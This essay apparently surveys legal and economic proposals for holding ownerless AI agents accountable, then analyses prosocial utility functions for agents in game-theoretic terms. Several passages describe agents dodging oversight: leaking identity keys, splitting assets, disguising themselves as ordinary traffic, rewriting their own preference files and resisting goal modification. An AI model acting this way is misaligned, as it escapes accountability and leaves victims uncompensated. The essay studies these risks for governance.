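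An A-corp needs a known human owner, and an untraceable agent has none. Cowen and Pearson also doubt that an agent would keep its misconduct inside the corporation. It could act without the key when it did not want a record, or leak the key so that a signature no longer identified anyone. It could also split its assets. In the accident example, an agent with 120 would take the precaution, but if it split the money evenly among ten A-corps and ran the risky activity through one of them, it would have only 12 at stake. Arbel and colleagues reply to the concern about splitting assets that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, because doing so would disrupt its business. Cowen and Pearson are not confident that this would deter an agent with few internal operations to disrupt.

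In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", which would be liable with their own assets for harm their AI agents cause. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, the A-corp's inventors object that the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of ownership, so a victim might not know which company to sue. Accounts differ on how much human involvement the original text required. Corporate lawyers interviewed for CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said each company would need a human administrator, whereas researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited in iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, concluded that AI agents could fill the whole board. In August, the governing party's Senate leader said the party would amend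 the bill to require responsible humans.

Delaware's version is stricter. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require each AI company to have an existing Delaware entity as its only member. That entity would have to prove that both it and the AI company had adequate capital, accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts and swear that it could shut the agent down. Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of the firm Norm Ai argued for the plan in Fortune (2026) because it gives damages claims a defined target. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the Secretary of State would run the scheme and Norm Ai is building it. Owners willing to meet these conditions would be easy to trace even without the scheme.

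Agents can also be registered without a company. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds legal protections, including limited liability, as an incentive to sign up. Full registration requires an agreed way of settling disputes and a surety bond, a third party's guarantee to pay if the bonded party does not meet its obligations. The registry would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and Werbach expects it to support an insurance market without any government mandate. This makes it one of the few proposals designed to work without a central authority. But an owner who plans to cause harm has little reason to register voluntarily, and limited liability could let other owners shift losses on to their agents' victims.

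Hadfield and colleagues report a design from a workshop in August 2026. Each agent would carry an identifier that, like a licence plate, means nothing to strangers but that a registry could link to a legal person if the agent did harm. The system would have to track agents that split, merge or exist for 20 milliseconds. Checking the identifier would be optional, which keeps small transactions easy but lets agents without one take part.

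### Refusing service, requiring capital and offering bounties

Rajagopalan borrows from the law of the sea to deal with agents that do not register. A ship that sails under no country's flag has no state to protect it, and lacking a flag is itself a ground for enforcement. In a passage that Cowen and Pearson quote, Rajagopalan proposes treating an agent that cannot show a registration as a stateless vessel, "presumptively unlawful", which every compliant provider may refuse to serve. The agent would find it increasingly hard to rent computing power or move money, so nobody would have to catch it. Cowen and Pearson suggest also making anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does.

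The rule works only as far as providers follow it. An agent can turn to a provider abroad, run on privately owned hardware or use stolen credentials, and Cowen and Pearson concede that the scheme would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. The analogy with ships also fails for compensation. A court that cannot find a ship's owner can still sell the ship to pay the victims, but a copy of a program may have no resale value, particularly if other copies are still running.

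Cowen and Pearson therefore explore, without recommending it, whether agents should have to hold capital, as banks do. In the accident example, a deposit of more than 60 would make a selfish agent take the precaution. For this to work, the agent must last long enough to be affected by the loss, it must value money, and a court must be able to take the deposit. An agent without an owner would also have to earn the deposit before it registers, so it must already have operated outside the system. It could also pay a person to open an account in that person's name.

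Insurance could replace the deposit. If an insurer covers the full 100 and charges the expected loss, the premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so even an agent with few assets gains by spending 3 on the precaution. But the insurer has to know whether the agent takes the precaution, and an agent can escape its claims history by dropping its identity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have not yet priced most of the risk from AI agents, and that more policies now exclude it.

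A fine can also lead an agent to treat misconduct as acceptable as long as it pays the fine. And an agent that can edit its own instructions could decide to disregard fines when choosing what to do. Cowen and Pearson think this would often hurt the agent, because nearly every agent needs money for computing.

Fagan proposes giving an ownerless agent a new owner. If the agent is on a private server, the server's owner would get it, as a landowner gets the crops that grow on the land. If it is on a public cloud service, it would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access to it, as a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. The new owner would take on the agent's taxes and liabilities. If an agent is worth less than it costs to catch, a government or charity could pay a bounty. Fagan argues against declaring such agents government property, because the government would not control them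 until it caught them and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

Capture would be hard. American law currently forbids the break-ins it would require, and a malicious agent can disguise itself as ordinary traffic. Catching one copy may leave others running, so a bounty would have to depend on finding them all, which would be hard to verify. A bounty might also tempt someone to release an agent secretly and collect the reward for catching it.

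James Broughel, responding to Cowen and Pearson, would put the duties on intermediaries. Computing and payment firms would also collect a fee on each agent transaction, low enough for ordinary users to ignore but ruinous for an agent that makes millions of them. A similar charge of a penny per email would have ended spam, but there was no intermediary to collect it. Broughel acknowledges that governments have abused their power over intermediaries, as when the US Justice Department pressed banks in 2013 to drop lawful businesses that it disliked, and he wants any rule set openly in law. Like a charge on computing, the fee would deter only harms that grow with volume.

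### Preferences that outlast the owner

All these sanctions work only if the agent wants something the law can withhold. Cowen and Pearson go further and argue that capital requirements would mainly restrain agents already inclined to behave well, as speeding fines restrain drivers who mostly obey the law. If so, even a well-enforced regime would depend on the preferences somebody gave the agents.

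Built-in preferences can sustain cooperation without anyone collecting a payment. An agent built to subtract 3 from its utility whenever it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still prefer to cooperate if its owner died, the shell company behind it dissolved or the agent moved to another country. Its preference would not depend on how often defection was detected, how easily the agent could get a new identity or whether it had any assets.

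Hadfield and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind as a starting point, in which developers train agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human explicitly tells them to use one. They fear that an agent shut out of the banking system would turn to cryptocurrency, and they think identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a broader version in which developers design agents to follow existing law. One test is whether a human would break the law by taking the same action, so the test can guide an agent that has no legal status. It cannot cover laws written only for AI agents, since no human could break those.

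Defaults make preference design more promising for these agents. Cowen and Pearson observe that people who released OpenClaw bots had generally configured them the same way as everyone else. If an owner does nothing, an agent stays unregistered and uninsured, but it also keeps the preferences its makers built in. Preference design is therefore most likely to work when owners are careless, die or lose track of their agents, and much less likely to work when someone releases an agent to do harm.

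Such a person can usually remove the preferences first. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it towards other goals, and merging it with another model may change its behaviour in ways that neither developer intended. Even a model's own developer may do this. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had removed the safety guardrails for the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that cooperative prompting or training helps only when providers and users choose to deploy it.

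An agent might also change its own preferences. OpenClaw bots take part of their character from a "Soul" file that they can rewrite. The default text asks them to tell the user if they do, but a bot without a user has nobody to tell. Cowen and Pearson, however, draw on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that nearly all intelligent systems will try to protect their goals from modification. If so, an agent that valued cooperation would try to keep that value, because it would cooperate less without it, and a selfish agent would resist attempts to make it cooperative.

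The builder also has to get the preferences right in advance, because nobody can send a correction to an agent they cannot find, whereas a legislature can raise a tax that turns out too low. If the builder taught the agent only not to hoard restaurant tables, it may still hoard medical appointments. Other agents also have no simple way to tell what it prefers, and checking this is a separate technical problem.

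Giving an agent good preferences also doesn't compensate the people it harms. Cowen and Pearson imagine a well-meaning agent that accidentally drains someone's bank account for a good cause. The victim would still need a bond, an insurer or an owner to get the money back.

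## Which preferences make cooperation an equilibrium

An agent that subtracts 3 from its utility whenever it defects will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only because its builder has labeled one of the two actions as defection. In an open system, the agent will face choices that nobody has labeled. Economists have developed utility functions that calculate an action's value from the material payoffs and therefore also apply to situations the builder did not foresee. They developed most of these functions to describe people, whose social preferences Fehr and Charness (2024) survey, but a builder can also use them to specify an agent's preferences.

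To test a utility function on the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that both agents have it and know that they do. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if an agent facing a cooperator gets at least as much utility from cooperating as from defecting. Mutual defection may remain an equilibrium, in which case the agents can get stuck there. The material payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

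### Altruism

The simplest of these utility functions adds a multiple of social welfare to the agent's own payoff:

U = u + λW

Here u is the agent's material payoff, W is the sum of everyone's, and λ is the prosocial weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's utilities are:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 6λ | 5λ |
| **Agent defects** | 5 + 5λ | 1 + 2λ |

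If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when λ is 2 or more. If the other agent defects, cooperating is at least as good when λ is 1/3 or more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when λ is at least 2, and mutual defection is an equilibrium only when λ is at most 1/3.

Between these values, one agent cooperates while the other exploits it. At λ = 1, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets a utility of 10 from defecting and 9 from cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so neither gains by changing its choice. Social welfare is 5, compared with 2 for selfish agents, but the defector receives the whole payoff and the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1. If the agents can randomise, there is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates two-thirds of the time and receives an average payoff of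 2.56.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest weight λ on social welfare that makes some welfare optimum an equilibrium. In a game with one optimum, the level is the largest ratio of an agent's gain from departing from the optimum to the resulting loss of social welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers social welfare by 1, so the level is 2. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the level, so a builder can measure payoffs in dollars or cents.

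Other papers write altruism differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. An agent with λ = 2 makes the same choices as one that maximises its own payoff plus 2/3 of the other's. In general, λ corresponds to a weight of

a = λ / (1 + λ)

on the other agent's payoff. A third version gives weight 1 − δ to the agent's own payoff and δ to the others' payoffs, and there the same agent has δ = 0.4. Apt and Schäfer give the conversions and show that the choice of formula does not affect which optima the agents can sustain, as long as δ is at most one half.

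The weight agents need also depends on how many others their actions affect. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 3. With two agents the selfishness level is 1/2, but with eleven it is 1/29, because each act of cooperation benefits ten others. In a public goods game, where the group doubles all contributions and divides the result equally, the level instead rises with the size of the group, from 0.5 for four agents to 0.98 for a hundred. This is because the total benefit of a contribution stays the same while the contributor's own share of it shrinks.

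In the fishery, the threshold for λ is again the private gain divided by the social loss. An agent that expects the others to scramble for next month's fish can take a ton now, or leave it to double and get only 0.4 tons next month. Taking it now gives the agent 0.6 tons more and the group 1 ton less, so an agent with λ above 0.6 leaves it in the water.

In some games, no finite λ is enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a standard model of the tragedy of the commons and for two standard models of competing firms. In such games, agents choose an amount from a continuous range. If an agent slightly increases its amount from the optimum, its gain is roughly proportional to the increase, but the loss of social welfare is roughly proportional to the square of the increase. The ratio of gain to loss therefore grows without limit as the increase shrinks.

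Agents can come close to the social optimum even in a game with an infinite selfishness level. Suppose two agents use amounts x and y of a shared server with a capacity of 1, and the first agent's payoff is x(1 − x − y). Selfish agents each use 1/3, for a social welfare of 0.222. The best possible is 0.25, when each uses 1/4. No finite λ leads the agents to this optimum, but with λ = 2 each uses 3/11, for a social welfare of 0.248, which is within 1% of the best possible.

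### A tax the agent charges itself

If an altruistic agent puts a weight a on the other agent's payoff, that weight works like the rate of a corrective tax on harm. Defecting on a cooperator gains the agent 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3, so an altruist subtracts 3a from its utility and cooperates if 3a is at least 2. Defecting on a defector gains the agent 1 and reduces the other's payoff by 4, so an altruist cooperates if 4a is at least 1. At a = 1, the agent subtracts the whole harm, as if an authority had charged it the full corrective tax.

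The same equivalence holds in models of road traffic. In Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, a selfish driver on a road with traffic x considers only its own delay, ℓ(x). An altruistic driver considers

ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is how much each driver's delay rises as traffic increases. The second term is the delay that the driver imposes on everyone else, and it is also the toll that a planner would charge a selfish driver. If every driver is fully altruistic, traffic reaches the lowest possible total delay on any road network, without tolls.

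Like other built-in preferences, this self-charged tax works without detection or collection. But the agent still has to know how much harm it does, and its only advantage over a tax authority is that it may have better information. Its estimate can be somewhat wrong without changing its choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives the other's payoff full weight still cooperates if it estimates the harm of 3 at anything above 2. If it estimates the harm at 1.5, it defects despite that full weight. Overestimating harm is also a problem, because the agent then passes up actions that would have benefited its owner more than they harmed anyone else.

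### Kantian preferences

An altruist looks at what its action does to others. A Kantian agent looks at what would happen if others acted the same way. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, turned it into a utility function. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from choosing x when the other agent chooses y. The utility is then

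U = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first term contains the agent's actual payoff, and the second contains the payoff it would get if the other agent also chose x. The Kantian weight κ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that considers only what would happen if both acted alike. Alger and Weibull arrived at this function by studying which preferences evolution would favour. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a target for language-model agents.

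| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if κ is at least 1/2, and mutual defection is one if κ is at most 1/3. Between these values, one agent again exploits the other. A Kantian agent needs a smaller weight to cooperate than the 2/3 an altruist needs, because the two weigh the temptation of 2 against different losses. Alger and Weibull (2017) explain in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that an altruist counts what its defection takes from the other agent, which is 3 here. A Kantian agent counts the drop from defecting alone to defecting together, from 5 to 1, which is 4. Altruism needs the smaller weight in games where the loss to the other agent is the larger of the two.

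These thresholds assume that agents must either cooperate or defect. If they can randomise, a Kantian agent can evaluate what would happen if both followed a rule such as "defect one time in ten". By Alger and Weibull's formulas, full cooperation then requires κ of at least 2/3, and full defection is an equilibrium only up to κ = 1/4. At κ = 1/2, both agents cooperate two-thirds of the time. Altruists with λ = 1, which means a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, cooperate equally often in their randomised equilibrium. A builder who sets κ to exactly 1/2 would therefore get full cooperation from agents that cannot randomise, but only partial cooperation from agents that can.

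*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that the Kantian term has mathematically the same effect as a false belief that one's own choice changes the other's. But a Kantian agent need not hold this belief. It can correctly predict that the other will defect and still give some weight to what would have happened if both had cooperated.

The economist John Roemer changed the definition of equilibrium instead of the utility function. In the simplest version of Kantian equilibrium, each agent chooses the action it would most like everyone to choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is cooperation, because each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agents keep their selfish utility functions, but they compare only outcomes in which all act alike, so they never consider defecting on a cooperator. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their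 Kant-Q learning algorithm on this idea. They note that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, no other outcome without randomising improves on this equilibrium for one agent without making another worse off, although agents that randomise can sometimes do better. They also acknowledge that defectors can exploit agents that follow this rule.

In large groups, Kantian preferences also act like a tax that people charge themselves for the harm they do. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) models a market in which each purchase does environmental harm z, spread over the whole population. Consumers with Kantian weight κ buy only if the good is worth more to them than its price plus κz. If they know z but overlook that the government returns the tax revenue to the public, the best tax is (1 − κ)z, which is half the harm when κ = 1/2.

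If consumers do take the returned revenue into account, they count κ times the difference between the harm and the tax against a purchase, in addition to its price. Under a full corrective tax this difference is zero, so they behave like selfish consumers and the full tax remains the best one. This is useful for agents that move between taxed platforms and the open internet, because the same preferences would restrain them only where a tax had not already done so. The builder would have to make sure the agent knows about the revenue. Suppose κ is 1/2 and the harm and the tax are both 4. An agent that overlooks the revenue will refuse a purchase worth 5 more than the good costs to produce, because it counts 4 for the tax and 2 for the harm.

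A quota can make Kantian preferences irrelevant. Once a binding quota fixes total emissions, everyone buying more would raise the price of permits but not emissions. Fosgerau and Weibull show that if the quota is tight enough, there is an equilibrium in which consumers who understand the system act as selfish ones would, unless they are fully Kantian (κ = 1).

### Inequity aversion

Some people give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that a concern for equity could explain why people exploit free-riding opportunities in some experiments and maintain cooperation in others. For two agents, their utility function is

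U = u − α · max(v − u, 0) − β · max(u − v, 0)

where u is the agent's own payoff and v the other's. The parameter α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is below 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 and ends up 5 ahead, so its utility is 5 − 5β, where β is its aversion to being ahead. Mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 with no inequality. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium once β reaches 0.4. But mutual defection also gives both agents equal payoffs, while an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 and falls 5 behind, for a utility of −5α, where α is its aversion to being behind. An agent will therefore not cooperate with a defector, however much it dislikes inequality.

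A stronger dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder to start. With α and β both at 0.6, an agent cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 80% likely to do so. If α is 1, the required probability rises to about 86%.

The same dislike can support cooperation if agents are able to punish. Suppose an agent that has cooperated with a defector can then pay 1 to take 3 from it. Punishing changes their payoffs from 0 and 5 to −1 and 2, which narrows the gap from 5 to 3. An agent with α above 1/2 will pay, although it gains no money. A selfish agent that expects this gets 2 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain why people in experiments maintain stable cooperation when they can punish free riders at their own expense. In an open system, the punishing agent would first need some way to reach the defector.

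If an agent's utility contains both the Kantian term and the penalty for being ahead, half of each threshold (κ = 1/4 and β = 0.2) is enough for mutual cooperation.

### Reciprocity

Altruists and Kantian agents with high enough weights cooperate even with an agent they know will defect. Reciprocal agents instead treat others according to how they are treated. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents this as a changing weight on the other player's payoff, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment.

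In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent needs a weight of at least 2/3 on the payoff of an agent it expects to cooperate, and at most 1/4 on that of an agent it expects to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. A negative weight makes an agent willing to lower its own payoff to retaliate. With a weight of −1/2, for example, it would give up 1 unit of its own payoff to reduce the other's by 3. Negative weights are risky where agents misread each other, since two agents that each mistake an accident for hostility may punish each other.

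Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use a simpler form, in which a conditional cooperator gets a bonus b whenever both agents cooperate. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + b, so it is an equilibrium if b is at least 2. An agent with a larger bonus cooperates if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least

1 / (b − 1)

With b = 3, that is one half. Suppose conditional cooperators mix with selfish agents and nobody can tell them apart. If fewer than half of the agents are conditional cooperators, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, even when two conditional cooperators meet. Raising the bonus to 5 would let them cooperate when only a quarter of the agents are conditional cooperators.

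An agent's preferences can also depend on the other agent's preferences. For example, an agent could give weight only to the payoffs of agents that give weight to its own. Two such agents could cooperate the first time they meet without letting selfish agents exploit them, but each would need a way to check the other's preferences.

For agents that choose a definite action, the conditions in the Prisoner's Dilemma are:

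| Preferences | Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | Mutual defection is an equilibrium | Response to a known defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | λ ≥ 2 | λ ≤ 1/3 | Cooperates if λ > 1/3 |
| Kantian | κ ≥ 1/2 | κ ≤ 1/3 | Cooperates if κ > 1/3 |
| Inequity aversion | β ≥ 0.4 | Always | Defects |
| Bonus for mutual cooperation | b ≥ 2 | Always | Defects |

The last two columns show a trade-off. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector is safe from exploitation, but two such agents can remain stuck in mutual defection. An agent with enough altruism or Kantian concern to escape mutual defection will also let a selfish agent exploit it.

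### Several equilibria at once

Altruism removes mutual defection from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not bad equilibria in general. The selfishness level guarantees only that some equilibrium is optimal. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a jointly provided service shows how weak this guarantee can be. The lower choice sets the quality, and the bonus is 4 for the lower number or 2 for a tie, so selfish agents undercut each other from a quality of 7 down to 0.

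When both pick 7, an agent that drops to 6 gains 1 and lowers social welfare by 2. If λ is at least 1/2, neither agent wants to undercut, and the best outcome is an equilibrium. But every other tie is then an equilibrium too, including the one at 0. If both agents pick 0 and one moves up alone, the service does not improve. The agent that moves up loses a bonus of 2 to the other, so social welfare stays the same and no λ, however large, makes an agent move first.

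Kantian preferences do better than altruism here. If both agents pick 0, each has a utility of 2. An agent that switches to 7 gets an actual payoff of 0, but it would get 9 if the other switched too, so its utility is 9κ. It will switch if κ is above 2/9. The threshold is highest when both pick 6, where κ must exceed 2/3. Above that value, picking 7 is the best choice whatever the other agent does. Alger and Weibull also find that, in coordination games generally, Kantian preferences can remove inefficient equilibria, while altruism cannot.

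### Agents in different positions

Kantian reasoning can fail when the best outcome requires agents to do different things. In the game with the lever and the door, one agent must pull the lever and lose 1 so that the other can open the door and gain 10. An altruist that sees the other waiting at the door will pull the lever if λ is above 1/9, because it loses 1 and social welfare rises by 9. A fully Kantian agent that has to pick one action compares what happens if both agents pull with what happens if both wait. Each loses 1 if both pull and nothing if both wait, so it waits and neither agent gets out.

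Randomising helps only partly. If each agent pulls the lever with a probability of 45%, the best common probability for a single attempt, their combined payoff averages about 4 instead of 9.

A better solution is to apply the Kantian test to rules instead of actions. If both agents follow the rule "whoever is nearer to the lever pulls it", they count as acting alike and get the full 9. Fosgerau and Weibull use this method for consumers who value goods differently. The consumers are all in the same position before they learn how much the good is worth to them, so each can evaluate a rule that says when to buy. In the same way, an agent that buys data could evaluate a rule for both buyers and sellers as if it were equally likely to be either. But agents from different makers would have to agree on what the positions are and how likely each one is, which the utility function doesn't specify.

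Roemer proposes Kantian equilibrium for games in which agents choose how much to contribute. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises it as a set of contributions at which no agent would prefer all the others to change theirs by the same factor. According to *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026), each agent assumes that if it changes its contribution, everyone else will change theirs in proportion. This gives "acting alike" a meaning even when agents contribute different amounts, but other meanings are possible.

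Suppose two agents each receive the total of both contributions. Contributing x costs the first agent x²/2 and the second 2x², four times as much. An agent might consider what would happen if everyone multiplied their contribution by the same factor, or if everyone added the same amount. The two tests lead to different outcomes:

| | Contributions | Payoffs | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 1 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 1.125 | 1.875 |
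| Everyone changes by the same factor | 1.5 and 0.75 | 1.125 and 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Everyone changes by the same amount | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 2.5 |

Changing by the same amount yields the highest social welfare, but it leaves the first agent worse off than selfish behaviour would. Changing by the same factor gives both agents the same payoff and makes neither worse off, but social welfare is a tenth below the maximum. If one agent uses the first test and the other uses the second, they will not settle on either outcome.

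### When altruism makes things worse

Altruism can weaken the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games. Under grim trigger, where an agent responds to any defection by defecting forever, selfish agents cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as one today. A little altruism helps by making defection less tempting. At λ = 1/3, the next round's payoff has to be worth only a third as much. Above λ = 1/3, however, an altruist would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it, so the threat is no longer credible. Until λ reaches 2, agents still need a threat of punishment to cooperate. They could use a different punishment, in which the offender has to cooperate while its victim defects, but they would need to have settled on it beforehand.

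Alger and Weibull discuss two earlier models with similar results. In Bernheim and Stark's model, two agents repeatedly share goods. In a numerical example, the more altruistic the agents are, the more they must value the future for cooperation to last. Altruists treat each other fairly well even after cooperation breaks down, so they have less to fear from a breakdown. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, people save too little for old age because they expect those who care about them to help. All of them would be better off if they could commit not to help.

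Congestion is the clearest case of altruists making a whole system slower. Brown studies traffic in which some drivers are fully altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are selfish. In a small example, fifty delivery vehicles and fifty commuters can use a shared road, where each vehicle adds 0.2 minutes to the journey of everyone on it. The commuters also have a road of their own that always takes 10 minutes, and the delivery vehicles have a detour that always takes 19. If everyone is selfish, the delivery vehicles use the shared road, the commuters use their own, and every journey takes 10 minutes.

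If the delivery vehicles become altruistic, each counts the 10 minutes it spends on the shared road plus about 10 minutes of delay it causes others there. The total is about 20 minutes, so it takes the 19-minute detour instead. Selfish commuters then move onto the shared road until it is as slow as before. Commuters still take 10 minutes, but delivery vehicles now take 19, and the average journey rises from 10 minutes to 14.5. Each altruistic vehicle assumed that the shared road would stay less crowded after it left, but commuters took its place.

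Brown proves that when delay increases linearly with traffic, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can do up to 50% worse than an entirely selfish population on the class of networks studied. An entirely selfish population does at most a third worse than the optimum. The possible harm from mixing is greatest when half the drivers are altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or one. It also grows as delay rises more steeply with traffic, and total delay can double if delay rises with the square of traffic.

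These are worst cases, and they depend on some drivers having roads that others cannot use. Brown cites earlier results showing that adding altruists never increases total delay on parallel roads open to everyone. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) looks for conditions that guarantee an improvement on more complicated networks. The mix of altruistic and selfish agents is the relevant case for open systems, since no builder controls all the agents that use a shared server or road.

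Caragiannis and colleagues had already found in 2010 that altruism can do harm in congestion games with a limited number of players. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which recommends λ for AI agents, replies that these games are not social dilemmas, because no action is cooperative in all circumstances. In the example above, leaving the shared road helps others only if nobody takes the freed space. These games do fall outside the definition of a social dilemma, but an agent with a fixed λ will meet both kinds of game and may not know which one it is in.

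Savva and colleagues raise a problem with a more extreme kind of altruism, which they study through Berge equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, each agent's opponents jointly do the best they can for that agent, so with two agents, each maximises the other's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the other agent's payoff from 0 to 3 if that agent cooperates and from 1 to 5 if it defects, so both cooperate.

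Designing rules for such agents is difficult when the designer doesn't know what they want. At a minimum, the rules should never select an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers. Savva and colleagues prove that if the agents may rank the outcomes in any order without ties, the only rules that meet this requirement and reliably work always select the favourite outcome of one fixed agent. In equilibrium, each agent's opponents protect it from worse outcomes, and these protections conflict when the rules must work for every possible set of preferences. Selfish agents are easier to govern. When there are three or more, a designer can let one agent choose which other agent decides, but this rule fails among Berge altruists.

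The theorem is about agents that give no weight to their own payoffs. An agent that maximises u + λW always gives its own payoff more weight than anyone else's, so its choices still reveal something about what its owner wants. Savva and colleagues also cite Kucuksenel's work on a different design problem, where making agents more altruistic tends to bring the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

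## Prosocial agents under incomplete contracts

An agent with a large enough prosocial weight cooperates without any rule. Selfish agents need a good enough rule to cooperate, and Huang and colleagues argue that one is not always available. They prove that when a contract cannot distinguish certain situations, selfish agents fall short of the best possible social welfare, whatever rewards or penalties the contract contains. Agents that maximise u + λW can reach it if the prosocial weight λ is large enough.

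### Situations a contract cannot tell apart

In the model, the world is in one of several possible situations, each with its own payoffs, and the agents know which one it is. The contract's author can only sort the situations into groups, called cells. The contract may include any fines, rewards, restrictions or advice for the agents, but these must be the same for every situation in a cell. Huang and colleagues call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation in it.

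The assistant that books two restaurants for the same evening is a simple case. Suppose that half of all double bookings are for two groups of diners, which are worth 1 to the agent's owner and harm nobody. The other half are hoarding, which is worth 2 to an owner who wants to decide later but harms other diners by 3. A platform that knows only the number of bookings can charge for the second one, but a fee high enough to stop hoarding, at least 2, also stops the useful bookings. If the platform allows every double booking, welfare rises by 1 in half the cases and falls by 1 in the other half, so the average change is 0. Stopping them all also gives 0. The best possible average is 0.5, when agents book twice only for two groups. An agent with λ above 2 does this without any fee, because hoarding gives its owner 2 but lowers social welfare by 1.

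Huang and colleagues borrow several explanations for incomplete contracts from economics. The parties may know a fact that they cannot prove to a court. A clause about a rare event may cost more to draft than it would save. Some situations are too complex to describe in full, and some rules are too expensive to enforce. The parties may also keep terms vague on purpose so they can adapt.

### Two firms with hidden effort

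The proof is easier to follow in a setting that Huang and colleagues also use, in which two firms' agents work on a joint project. Each agent decides whether to cooperate and how hard to work, and a contract can depend only on whether it cooperates. The paper gives formulas that add effort to a Prisoner's Dilemma. For the game with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, they produce these payoffs when both agents cooperate:

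| | Other agent works hard | Other agent slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works hard** | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3 |
| **Agent slacks** | 3, 2.17 | 2, 2 |

Without a contract, selfish agents both defect and get 0.67 each. Suppose a contract forces them to cooperate. Social welfare is highest, at 5.33, if both work hard, but an agent that slacks while the other works hard gets 3 instead of 2.67. A bonus b would not remove this incentive to slack, because the contract would have to pay it to an agent that slacks too, and 3 + b is still more than 2.67 + b. A fine fails for the same reason. Selfish agents therefore never both work hard in equilibrium, so social welfare in any equilibrium is below 5.33.

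In the general proof, the cooperation gap is the average of W* − W′ across situations, where W* is the highest social welfare possible in a situation and W′ is the highest that selfish agents can reach in an equilibrium under the contract. The difference is never negative, and it is positive wherever no best outcome is an equilibrium, so the average is positive if such situations have any chance of occurring. Huang and colleagues also show that the gap is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest amount by which any suboptimal outcome falls short of the best one.

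A positive gap may still be small. In the example, selfish agents under the contract have an equilibrium in which one works hard and the other slacks. In this equilibrium, the contract raises social welfare from 1.33 to 5.17, and prosocial preferences can add only 0.17 more. The agents do worse if they cannot settle who slacks. In the equilibrium where each works hard a third of the time, social welfare averages 4.67.

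Closing even a small gap can require a large prosocial weight. Slacking gains an agent 0.33 and lowers social welfare by 0.17, so the weight λ must be at least 2. The gain is twice the loss in every game the formulas produce, so no smaller weight is enough in any of them.

### What the theorem assumes

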